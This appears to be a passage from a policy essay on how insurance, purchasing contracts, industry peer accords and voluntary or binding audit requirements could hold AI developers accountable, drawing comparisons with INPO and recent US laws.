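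Some insurers already sell such policies. The company behind the AIUC-1 certificate for agents, described earlier, ties its insurance to the tests. Armilla, a Canadian firm, assesses an AI system and then sells cover through the Lloyd's of London market that can pay out if the system's performance falls well below its initial level. This gives both insurer and customer a reason to measure performance carefully at the start. The policies are new, and there is little public evidence on how many claims they pay or whether customers have fewer accidents.

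Other insurers have moved to exclude AI from their cover. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to use standard wording from Verisk, which drafts policy forms for much of the industry, to exclude harm caused by generative AI from general business policies. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted an exclusion for almost any use of AI. An exclusion could push a business to look for specialist cover and accept the tests that come with it, but it could also leave the business uninsured without knowing it, since few small business owners read the endorsements to their policies.

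Insurers have good reason to be nervous about covering AI, because if a hundred shops use the same model, one bad update can produce a hundred claims at once. Fires usually hit one shop at a time, so the other shops' premiums can cover the loss. Insurers also have decades of accident records for fires but few for AI, and each new model makes those few less useful.

Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments quickly approve or reject insurers' requests for AI exclusions, so that companies know what their policies cover. They also recommend that government contracts require frontier developers to carry explicit cover for AI risks. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* proposes making catastrophe insurance compulsory for developers, partly because the most reckless ones are the least likely to buy it voluntarily.

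### Buyers and peers

A buyer can refuse to sign a contract without evidence. Business customers made security audits routine for American software companies this way, though no general law required them. The practice has begun to spread to AI. Microsoft, for example, asks suppliers for an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate if it considers their AI systems sensitive.

Buyers can press vendors to accept audits when the vendors need the sale. A hospital group can insist on audit rights from the small company that supplies its discharge tool, but an online shop has no such power over the developer of the underlying model, because losing one shop's business would barely affect it. Governments are large enough customers to demand audits from these developers. Brundage and colleagues want public buyers to require audits of frontier developers, with the strictest terms in fields such as health and defence.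 But a buyer in a hurry will be tempted to grant exceptions, especially if only two or three companies can do the job.

Peers can judge technical work that customers cannot. Under the White House accord, the six companies will meet regularly to agree on standards and best practice. This slightly resembles the early INPO, though none has agreed to let the others inspect it or see any grade it receives. Microsoft and Amazon have not signed the accord.

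### Voluntary or binding

People who favour voluntary schemes have three practical arguments: cost, capture and speed.

Cost is a weak argument against audits for the largest developers, since an audit would take a tiny share of their revenue. It is a stronger one for the small company selling the discharge tool, which might spend more on the audit than it earns from a hospital. A law can allow for this by requiring audits only above a threshold based on the company's size or on how dangerous the use is.

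Capture is a more serious worry. O'Brien and Miller reported for the Associated Press that in 2023, when OpenAI and others were calling for licences, smaller competitors and some experts feared that expensive rules would entrench rich companies. The same companies can capture a voluntary scheme more easily, because they write it. Six of them are now setting standards for their own controls. Publishing drafts and giving outsiders a vote would reduce the risk in both licensing and voluntary schemes.

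Voluntary schemes have tended to start faster than legal requirements. The utilities founded INPO within nine months of Three Mile Island, and signatories to the accord had about three months to hire auditors. Illinois passed its law in July 2026, but the first audits aren't due until 2028. Waiting for a better law has drawbacks too. California's failed bill SB 1047 would have required annual outside audits from 2026, the year of the Hugging Face attack. The governor's order that September revived parts of the bill, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

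Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told NPR that only robust liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the harm. This goes too far, since INPO shows that peers can add something a regulator doesn't. But although INPO was formally voluntary, a utility that refused to join would have had trouble getting insurance and would have drawn a great deal of attention from the NRC. Local Law 144 was compulsory, yet an employer could escape it by deciding privately that it didn't apply. Whether a scheme is formally voluntary therefore matters less than what happens to a company that ignores it. Under the accord, the consequence so far has been some embarrassment.

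Congress or a state could keep most of the accord's flexibility and still change that answer. It could leave the methods to the companies and their auditors, but require each developer to publish its auditor's name, the audit's scope and the report's due date. The law could also fine developers for every week a report is late, and require a board that leaves a serious finding open to publicly explain why within 90 days, as the US Transportation Secretary already must after a recommendation from accident investigators.
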